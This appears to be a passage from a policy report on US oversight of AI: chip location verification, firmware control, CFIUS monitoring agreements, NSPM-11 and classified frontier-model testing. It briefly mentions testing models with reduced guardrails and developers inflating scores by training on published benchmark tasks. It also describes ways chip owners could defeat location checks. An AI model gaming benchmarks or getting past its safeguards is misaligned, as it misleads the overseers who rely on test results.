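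Much less is known about the reports that companies had already filed. Trump's revocation included no instructions to the department on what to do with them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 restricts the disclosure of confidential business information but does not thereby require anyone to delete it. There appears to be no public account of how many companies reported, which departments received copies or whether they still have them. On the third test of reversal, access to information, new reports have stopped but the government may still hold the old ones. The Act also remains in force, so a future president could restore the reporting duty with another order.

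Reports lose value fairly quickly as companies build new clusters and train new models, but a list of data centre locations stays useful for longer because the buildings don't move.

### How a delayed signal shows where a chip is

Location verification would let BIS check where a chip is without sending anyone. In the best-developed version, a "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The signature proves which chip replied, and the time the reply took limits how far the chip can be from the server.

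Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal makes the trip twice. If *t* is the time between question and answer, and *v* the speed of the signal, the greatest possible distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds gives a distance of 200,000 × 0.010 / 2, or 1,000 kilometres. The chip is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delays.

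Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or in Singapore on a poor connection. The owner can delay a reply, but has no reason to if they want to pass the check, because a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further. Near a border, the method needs much faster replies. Showing that a chip is within 100 kilometres of a landmark requires a reply within one millisecond.

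Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could cheat by using a private high-speed line, which would make a chip seem closer than it is if the landmark bases its estimate on ordinary internet speeds. The physical limit is harder to beat, but it depends on the medium. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, which extends the 10-millisecond limit to 1,500 kilometres. An adversary who took over a landmark could falsify the timing, and one who extracted a chip's secret key could have a decoy in Singapore answer in its place. The method also cannot locate a chip stored in a crate or warehouse, because a chip must be running and online to reply.

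The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it could work in two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald chose it as a method that could be ready in about one. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which uses communication delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers.

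Hoefer (2025) also objects, in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone. But smuggling moves the chip itself, so a location check provides evidence of smuggling that a customer's paperwork cannot.

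### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would make some form of this monitoring compulsory. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 would have given the commerce secretary one year to require location verification on advanced chips before they went abroad. It would also have required licence holders to notify the government. Hoefer describes this duty, in the bill as first proposed, as a duty to report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, says that senators prepared in July to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, along with two other measures on chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that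 the Trump administration had endorsed none of the three.

According to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders had approved all three for the final defence package by early December, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, had agreed. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the package. The version Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that choice, companies might be able to comply by keeping records of what is in the building.

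Before the vote on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and the software can track where processors are for US government audits. Nvidia had earlier made the software optional, and an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The requirement comes from Nvidia's terms of business, so the tracking would continue until Nvidia dropped it, even if Congress repealed the Act in full.

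### Why hardware can outlast the law

Nvidia's power over its customers illustrates why a duty to build monitoring into chips is harder to reverse than a reporting duty. Companies stop reporting when a government repeals a reporting duty, but chips already sold still contain the monitoring after a repeal, and what happens next depends on who controls their software.

A chip's firmware is the built-in software that starts it and runs its basic functions. Manufacturers can design chips to accept new firmware only if it carries a digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret signing key. Owners of such chips cannot remove a monitoring function until the manufacturer writes, signs and distributes a version without it for them to install. Many chips also block older versions, so that an attacker cannot reintroduce a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International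 Agreements About AI Development* notes that the H100 appears to have this kind of protection, though probably not strong enough for enforcing a treaty. The same protection would stop a law-abiding owner from restoring the firmware from before monitoring began. A government that holds the signing key, or can compel the manufacturer to use it, could also add functions that were not mentioned in the original law.

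Location checks by signal delay are fairly easy to switch off, even though the secret key stays in the chip permanently. The key is harmless if nobody queries it. Closing the landmark servers would end the monitoring of every chip at once, with no action needed from the owners. A repeal law could set a date for the servers to close, and outsiders could check whether they still responded.

In other proposals, by contrast, a chip needs the authority's continuing permission to work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips might need regular cryptographic signatures to operate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the authorities could withhold the necessary signal from a batch of smuggled chips, making them useless and so discouraging smuggling. But if each permission lasted 90 days and parliament abolished the office that issues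 them, every lawful chip would also stop working within 90 days. The government could prevent this by issuing a permanent permission before closing the office, but only if the designers had provided for one. Otherwise the office would have to keep running, with its signing key and its list of chips, even after the law that created it was repealed.

Some researchers want to put a separate secure processor, called a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), next to each AI chip. The processor could run location checks, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a strong version would make these checks unnecessary, because governments could enforce rules on the chip remotely wherever it was. With such a version, an update could also replace one rule with another on hardware that customers had already bought. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*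 (2024) lists as an open question how to design secure hardware that nobody can use for unnecessarily broad surveillance.

Nvidia objects that all such mechanisms create a way into its chips. It wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Hoefer likewise argues that a tracking system would become a target for hackers and could reveal the location of sensitive sites to the people it was meant to thwart. Supporters of location checks reply that these require much less than critics fear. The chip identifies itself using a feature that advanced chips already have, and the landmark estimates its distance. The landmark does not need access to the owner's data or the ability to stop the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches.

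The passage the group quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still install one voluntarily, and another law could still require it. The supporters are right that a location check is not a kill switch, and the objection is much stronger against chips that need regular permission to run. But location checks and kill switches both depend on firmware that the manufacturer can change, so a customer who accepts a location check has to trust that no later update will turn it into a kill switch. A clause prohibiting such an update would answer Nvidia better than the present wording.

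### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The monitoring described so far runs through the Commerce Department or through companies. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, brings security agencies into direct contact with the companies that own AI systems and data centres. Section 4(c) directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director (acting through the agency's AI Security Center) to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI technology. They must consult the president's science adviser, and had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form the partnerships.

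The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging joint attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses, helping companies vet their personnel, and improving data centres' physical and computer security. The agencies may also do security research with companies and give them technical support like that given to weapons suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the scheme is voluntary, and the section does not give the agencies any power to enter a data centre or demand a customer list. In the terms used here, the agencies advise. But an engineer who helps secure a data centre learns its layout, its network and the names of the people who run it, and an agency that helps vet those people may learn much about their private lives.

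A plan for giving security agencies enough computing power of their own had a separate deadline of 3 September. The president's science adviser and the budget director lead the planning, in coordination with the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director. The plan should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI. The memorandum also requires the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI technology, which it defines broadly enough to include chips, data centre storage and cloud services. This information could help BIS find smuggled chips, but the memorandum does not require anyone to share it with BIS.

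Little public evidence shows whether the agencies met either deadline. The memorandum does not require them to name their partners or publish the agreements, and it provides for a classified annex. The published text sets no end date for the partnerships. Because companies join voluntarily, they can presumably leave, but the memorandum has no rule about returning or deleting what the agencies learned while those companies were members.

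When the government is the customer, the memorandum's policy section directs security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Foreign buyers of American chips could reasonably ask for the same protection against the US government.

Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, and section 4(c) gives neither BIS, which licenses chips, nor CAISI, which tests models, a part in the partnerships to secure data centres. If a later president withdrew the NSA from that work, the Energy Department could carry on some of it, but the Commerce Department would have had no formal opportunity to learn how.

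## Security officers and monitors inside companies

The partnerships planned under the June 2026 memorandum depend on companies agreeing to them. The US government can demand much more when a foreign investor wants to buy into an American company, because it can block the deal. CFIUS, the committee that reviews such deals, sometimes lets a risky one go ahead on condition that the company hires a government-approved security officer, pays for an outside monitor and opens its offices to inspectors. The people who do the daily monitoring then work for the company, and the agencies read their reports. To end such an arrangement, the government mainly has to end the duty to report, since it has few staff of its own to withdraw.

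### From the risk finding to a signed agreement

A foreign fund that wanted to buy 30 per cent of an American data-centre company would normally send CFIUS a notice describing the deal. The committee has 45 days to review it and can add up to 45 more for an investigation. Its regulations divide the risk into the threat from the buyer, the weak points of the American business, and the consequences for national security if the buyer exploited them. The director of national intelligence supplies the threat analysis. The committee might worry that the fund's engineers could reach the servers where a customer trains its models.

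If it finds such a risk, the committee can propose a mitigation agreement. It must base the conditions on its risk analysis and consider whether officials could verify and monitor them over the long term. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists the conditions it used, and several would suit a data centre. They include separate computer networks, limits on who may enter certain facilities, advance approval of visits by foreign nationals, and a duty to tell the government before moving stored data. The investor can refuse, but will probably lose the deal. In seven cases filed in 2025, the companies abandoned the deal because the committee found no conditions that would work or proposed conditions the companies would not accept.

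The report counts 37 notices to the committee from 2023 to 2025 involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, and 12 involving companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. It does not state how many of these ended in an agreement, or name the data-centre or chip companies that have signed agreements.

The Treasury then chooses the agencies that will monitor the company. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) found that the Defense Department led or co-led the most agreements at the end of 2022, followed by the Treasury. The Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Justice also monitored many, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation helped with vetting. Almost half of the Defense Department's agreements were about supply, for example to make sure the armed forces could still buy a product after its maker changed owners.

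The Treasury used to play a minor part in monitoring because it often lacked the expertise and staff. Since 2019 it has co-led every new agreement, and in 2025 it set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate foreign investments. These changes make it more likely that the civilian side could one day do the work alone. The monitoring agencies still bring Navy engineers, Army chemists and Energy Department physicists on visits that raise technical questions.

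### The officer, the monitor and the site visit

GAO reviewed 19 agreements, which it did not treat as a representative sample. Seventeen required the company to hire people who met set criteria. One gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to live in the United States, hold only US citizenship and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. A security officer handles everyday compliance, which in a data centre might mean checking who has keys to the server halls. Some agreements also require a security director, who sits on the board and makes sure that the board's strategic decisions comply with the agreement.

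The company nominates its security officers and monitors, and the monitoring agencies interview the candidates and approve or reject them. Those approved work for the company but must report suspected violations to the government, even when their own managers are responsible. If the company dismisses its security officer, it has to find a replacement the agencies will accept, and an agreement can also require the government's consent to the dismissal.

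Eight of the 19 agreements also required an outside firm to act as auditor or monitor. An auditor checks whether the company complied over a set period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the agencies. The company hires and pays the firm, but the agencies can reject its choice and comment on the work plan. The company could end the contract, but it would break the agreement if it did not hire an acceptable replacement. Because the government pays none of the cost, cuts to an agency's budget would not end the firm's work.

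Sixteen agreements let officials enter and inspect the company. The officials normally agree on an agenda with the company beforehand, then examine its facilities, records and computer systems and interview executives and ordinary staff. The agencies made 79 site visits in 2024 but only 40 in 2025, when lapses in government funding interrupted the committee's work. With 234 agreements in force, 40 visits a year is about one per company every six years. The agencies therefore depend heavily on what the security officers and monitors tell them.

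### Penalties, and the Marlink case

When a company breaks an agreement, the monitoring agencies can make it correct the problem, but all of CFIUS must agree by consensus to impose a fine. By October 2023, the committee had publicly reported only two such fines. One was $1 million in 2018 for repeated breaches, including a failure to set up required security policies. The other was $750,000 in 2019 for failing to control access to protected data. The committee later disclosed four more in its 2023 report and imposed another four for breaches in 2024.

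The report for 2025 disclosed none, though Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, warns that this does not mean there were none. The maximum fine has also risen. In April 2024, Treasury proposed raising it from $250,000 to at least $5 million per violation, according to JD Supra's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2023 Highlights*, and stricter penalty rules followed that November.

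A separate committee, Team Telecom, reviews foreign involvement in American telecommunications. The Justice Department chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, so no economic department has a seat. Team Telecom advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the civilian regulator that issues the licences. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Team Telecom negotiates security promises with the applicant, and the FCC then makes them conditions of the licence. A company that breaks these promises therefore also violates its licence.

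Marlink, a Texas-based provider of satellite communications, was the first company to face a penalty under this system. Morgan Lewis' *First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026) reports that the FCC approved a change in the company's ownership in 2022 on condition that it follow an agreement the Justice Department had negotiated. The agreement required Marlink to notify the department before giving any foreign employee access to its American communications infrastructure or customer information. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Marlink failed to submit at least 186 foreign employees for vetting. The Justice Department referred the matter to the FCC, and in January 2026 Marlink agreed to pay $175,000 and adopt a compliance plan.

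The payment is less than $1,000 per employee, which is unlikely to deter a large cloud company. The FCC can also revoke a licence, and in *FCC announces first-ever Team Telecom enforcement*, White & Case expects the agency to keep using that power when security concerns involve hostile countries. But for reversal, the duty Marlink broke matters more than the penalty, because it gave the Justice Department a continuing supply of names from inside a private company.

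Team Telecom would also be hard to abolish by revoking the executive order that formalized it. Oriishi notes that it had advised the FCC informally for more than twenty years before President Trump issued that order in April 2020. If a later president revoked the order, the FCC could go back to asking the same departments for advice.

### How often agreements end

CFIUS agreements generally have no end date, so the government has to decide to end each one. The termination rate in the table, calculated from the committee's annual reports, is the number of agreements terminated during a year divided by the number in force at the start of that year.

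| Year | In force at start | New agreements | Terminated | In force at end | Termination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 214 | 36 | 15 | 246 | 7.0% |
| 2024 | 246 | 17 | 25 | 242 | 10.2% |
| 2025 | 242 | 18 | 23 | 234 | 9.5% |

The opening figure for 2023 comes from Morrison Foerster's *The Long and Winding Road*, and the 2024 totals come from the committee's report for that year. The number of new agreements in 2024 comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Of these, 16 accompanied approved deals and one accompanied an abandoned deal. The rows do not add up exactly, partly because the reports count new agreements by the year in which the companies filed, while the totals also include conditions that the committee imposed without an agreement. GAO used a broader definition and counted almost 230 in force at the end of 2022, which would lower the 2023 rate to about 6.5 per cent.

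Terminations were rarer in earlier years. Weil's *The 2022 Annual CFIUS Report* put the rate at about 4 per cent in 2021 and 7 per cent in 2022. At the 2025 rate, half of the agreements now in force would remain in seven years.

The number of agreements in force has fallen since 2023, mainly because the committee signs fewer new ones. In 2025 it terminated slightly fewer agreements than in 2024, but it signed only about half as many as in 2023. If it had continued signing at the 2023 pace, the total would have kept growing.

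In February 2025 the Trump administration's America First Investment Policy called for agreements that consist of concrete actions a company can complete, instead of open-ended agreements. Lawyers disagree about whether this has had an effect. Pillsbury thinks the drop from 242 to 234 may reflect early attempts to carry out the policy, while A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that terminations fell despite it. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* says the committee was already attaching conditions to fewer deals before Trump returned to office. Dechert's argument is persuasive, since the number of new agreements fell in 2024 and barely changed in 2025.

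The termination rate also overstates how often the government decides that a company no longer needs watching. The committee may end an agreement because the foreign owner has sold its stake, the company has stopped making the sensitive product, or the Defense Department no longer buys it. GAO found one case in which a change of ownership ended an agreement and led to a new one. Other terminations may involve temporary conditions on abandoned deals, which usually have a defined end. The reports do not separate these causes. If ten of the 23 terminations in 2025 followed a sale, only 13 would have had other causes, or 5.4 per cent of the agreements in force at the start of the year. The reports also do not give the age of the agreements, so a reader cannot tell whether the oldest ones ever end.

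The law required the Treasury and the lead monitoring agency to review agreements periodically and end those that a threat no longer justified. But officials told GAO in its 2024 study that they did not know what evidence would justify a termination or how to settle disagreements about one, and that requests typically took many months. By February 2025 the committee had agreed on a written procedure and promised to consider every agreement for termination every two years, according to GAO's follow-up. Termination still requires consensus, so an agency that wants to keep an agreement can hold up its termination, much as a single department can keep a company on the Entity List. Terminations did not visibly rise in the procedure's first year, but a two-year cycle needs longer to show results.

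Termination ends the company's duty to report and the officials' right to inspect under that agreement. The agencies still keep their case files, as federal record-keeping rules require.

### Companies that hold classified contracts

A company that needs classified information for a government contract must obtain a facility clearance, even if it has no foreign owner. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, oversees these clearances for the department and many other agencies. The company must have a facility security officer, a cleared American citizen on its staff who makes sure the company protects the information and reports security problems. The company appoints and pays this officer, and can dismiss the officer if it tells the agency and finds a cleared replacement. The government can force the company to replace the officer by withdrawing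 the officer's personal clearance.

Foreign-owned companies face further conditions. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps seats on the board, but independent American directors join it and help to supervise the classified work. A proxy agreement transfers the owner's votes to cleared American citizens, who run the company largely without the owner, though the owner still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as whether to sell the business. In both arrangements, the company pays these Americans, and the government must approve them and their replacements. CFIUS has adopted some of the same tools, and its list for 2025 includes proxy agreements and voting trusts, in which trustees hold the foreign owner's shares.

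These roles have a clearer exit than most CFIUS agreements. A company that gives up classified work no longer needs its clearance, so it no longer needs the security officer or the special board, and it does not have to persuade a committee that a threat has passed. For an AI company that earns much of its income from defence contracts, however, giving up classified work could cost too much.

### People whom AI companies choose

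AI companies also recruit from intelligence agencies, though no law requires them to. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Its advisory council on national security includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

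The companies have good reason to want such people. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Anthropic has warned investors about job applicants who use false identities. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) gives a more commercial explanation, that former intelligence officials help companies win public contracts and reassure the administration. A company could hire the same person for both reasons.

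The company selects these employees, pays them and can dismiss them without asking an agency. They have left their former employers and are not on secondment, and neither article shows that they pass information back. Old friendships may still make it easier for an agency to get a reply from the company. A company that hired someone partly to reassure the government may also hesitate to dismiss that person. A repeal law could do little about either kind of influence, because no government power created it. The vetting help that agencies can offer under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 is different because serving officials provide it.

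In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would embed third-party evaluators to check its AI systems, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would not have to come from a security agency. Because the promises are voluntary, each company can presumably choose whom to admit and end the arrangement, unless it signs a contract that limits these choices. It is unclear who would pay the evaluators, or whether one who reported something embarrassing could stay.

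A company can withdraw from a promise to admit evaluators much more easily than from a CFIUS agreement, but this also weakens the oversight. An evaluator the company can dismiss has less reason to press an unwelcome finding than a monitor whose removal would bring in the government. A contract could guarantee evaluators a fixed term and payment from an independent fund, without letting a security agency choose or dismiss them.

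## Testing frontier models in the United States

Outsiders had already examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before Amodei and Altman promised evaluators in September 2026. In 2024 both companies agreed to let a civilian office of the Commerce Department, now CAISI, test their models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second, classified testing process in which the NSA director has the deciding role, and soon afterwards White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Congress passed no law to move the task from CAISI to the NSA, so a later president could move it back without Congress, though it is less certain that CAISI could then do the work.

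### CAISI's voluntary agreements

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. CAISI was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute under President Biden, when it developed tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it at the start of Trump's second term, but it kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links these agreements to the administration's July 2025 promise to check models for national security risks. The civilian centre was therefore doing security work before the NSA became involved.

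Under the agreements, a developer lets the centre test a model before release, often in a version with reduced guardrails. Guardrails make a model refuse dangerous requests, so reducing them helps testers find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. The centre can also test models after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reports that Microsoft agreed to develop shared datasets and testing methods with government scientists, and that its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, credited CAISI with "technical, scientific and national security expertise".

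The centre did this with few people and little computing power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that it lacked the technical staff and compute that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the centre's entire $10 million annual budget would pay for 40 people and no computing time.

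CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took the job. Some officials thought the White House's quarrel with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, was still serving as acting director.

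### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House began to consider a formal review of new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a later one would have given the government access to each model for 90 days. Trump called off a planned signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut the access period to 30 days.

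Section 3 of the White House order put three officials in charge of building the new process. They are the treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary acting through the director of NIST. This puts NIST at the second of the five levels of involvement, required consultation. The order does not mention CAISI.

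The three officials' first task was to create a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a software flaw and measures whether the model can turn it into a working attack. Such tasks are worth keeping secret because developers could train a model on published ones to inflate its score, and hackers could use any that involve unrepaired flaws.

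The officials also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. Suppose the benchmark had 200 tasks and the threshold were 120. A developer whose model solved 123 would learn that the model was covered, but would see the underlying assessment only "as appropriate". If five of the tasks were faulty and the model had solved them by accident, its true score would be 118, but the developer would have little chance of discovering the mistake.

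The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could mean setting the threshold, designating each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, takes it to mean both, and objects that the official who sets the standard also judges whether a model meets it. The ambiguity makes little practical difference, because whoever controls the threshold of a secret test largely controls which models pass.

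Before deciding, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director (a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The NSA director need not consult NIST, which has a right to comment on how the process works but no guaranteed say in the determination.

The third part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a company planned to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else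 on 1 May, the government's access could begin as early as 30 January.

The government may need some access even earlier. It cannot tell whether a model is covered without a benchmark result, and a company cannot run a classified test on its own computers unless the government clears its staff and facilities. The government would therefore probably have to test the model before the company knew that the 30-day arrangement applied. The order sets no limit on this first round of testing.

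Access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but the order does not define them or require agencies to delete anything afterwards. The order also has no end date or provision for review.

Section 3 ends with a safeguard for developers, which says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to impose such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose model the government kept for 45 days could not sue under the order to get it back.

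### How the process worked in its first months

By the week after the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to the Hindustan Times article, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

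The halt had at least one exception. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model's ExploitBench score with those of other models. A report on a Chinese model may have been easier to approve than one on an American company's model. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing, and in November the Associated Press still described the research as halted.

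The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details when the White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. If so, the framework changed who was in charge of testing more than it changed the methods.

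The White House kept the framework secret. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". He also spoke of working closely with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, which suggests that CAISI still had some part in the process. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, said the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law on these reviews. His organisation asked the White House to publish the framework.

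Secrecy also affects companies that want to take part. A small developer not invited to the briefing would not know what the government would do with its model when deciding whether to submit it.

In August the White House told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. This is a strange gap if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June.

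Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He was talking about more than testing. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* explains that the agency was in talks with developers to carry out the White House's testing directive, but also wanted to acquire and use advanced AI more quickly. Kosiba did not say whether the pre-release arrangement was fully running or whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

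Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had also been asked in autumn to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. Neither group could point to a published document that defined it. An unwritten reporting line is hard to revoke because a later director would first have to find out about it.

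### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force under intelligence director Jay Clayton, in a social media post on 4 October. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the post gave no timeline for the group and did not explain what authority it would have. The White House later confirmed that Trump had formally established the task force. Outsiders know about its duties mainly from a charter that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained.

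According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. Two of the three vice chairs come from civilian agencies, but the chair and the defence members give security officials considerable influence.

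The charter covers AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water supplies and biosecurity. The group must consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Mia Armitage writes in a Hindi-language explainer that the group may also look at automatic alerts. According to Armitage, the charter gives the group the aim of preventing excessive regulation and "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the bodies meant to regulate them.

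A duty to report breaches would give the government much more information than the voluntary framework does. Whoever received regular reports of what goes wrong inside AI companies could build up a detailed picture of each company's defences, so the choice of recipient matters at least as much as the duty. If the reports went to Clayton's office, Congress would be giving an intelligence body a new role while making the industry more open.

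The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or later if it began with the formal establishment. Press accounts of the charter give no end date for the task force itself. Many task forces end once they have reported, but this one also has the continuing job of coordinating federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies. Nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

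It is also unclear whether the leadership belongs to Clayton or to his office. He had been director of national intelligence only since August. He had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he cites how it developed risk models with the industry as an example for AI. Trump may have chosen him more for this experience than for his intelligence post. But as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, the head of US intelligence now leads discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. Intelligence would lose its leading role without any reform if Clayton changed jobs and kept the task force, whereas the role would have become attached to the office if his successor as director inherited the task force.

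Democrats in Congress had different criticisms of the force. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authorisation from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would produce concrete protections. The next president can easily abolish a body that has no statute, but Congress also has no statute in which to limit that body's access to information or set an end date.

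### Who should do the testing

The officials who favoured a larger role for security agencies have said little publicly about their reasons. According to the Hindustan Times article, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies wanted a greater role because of the cyber risks.

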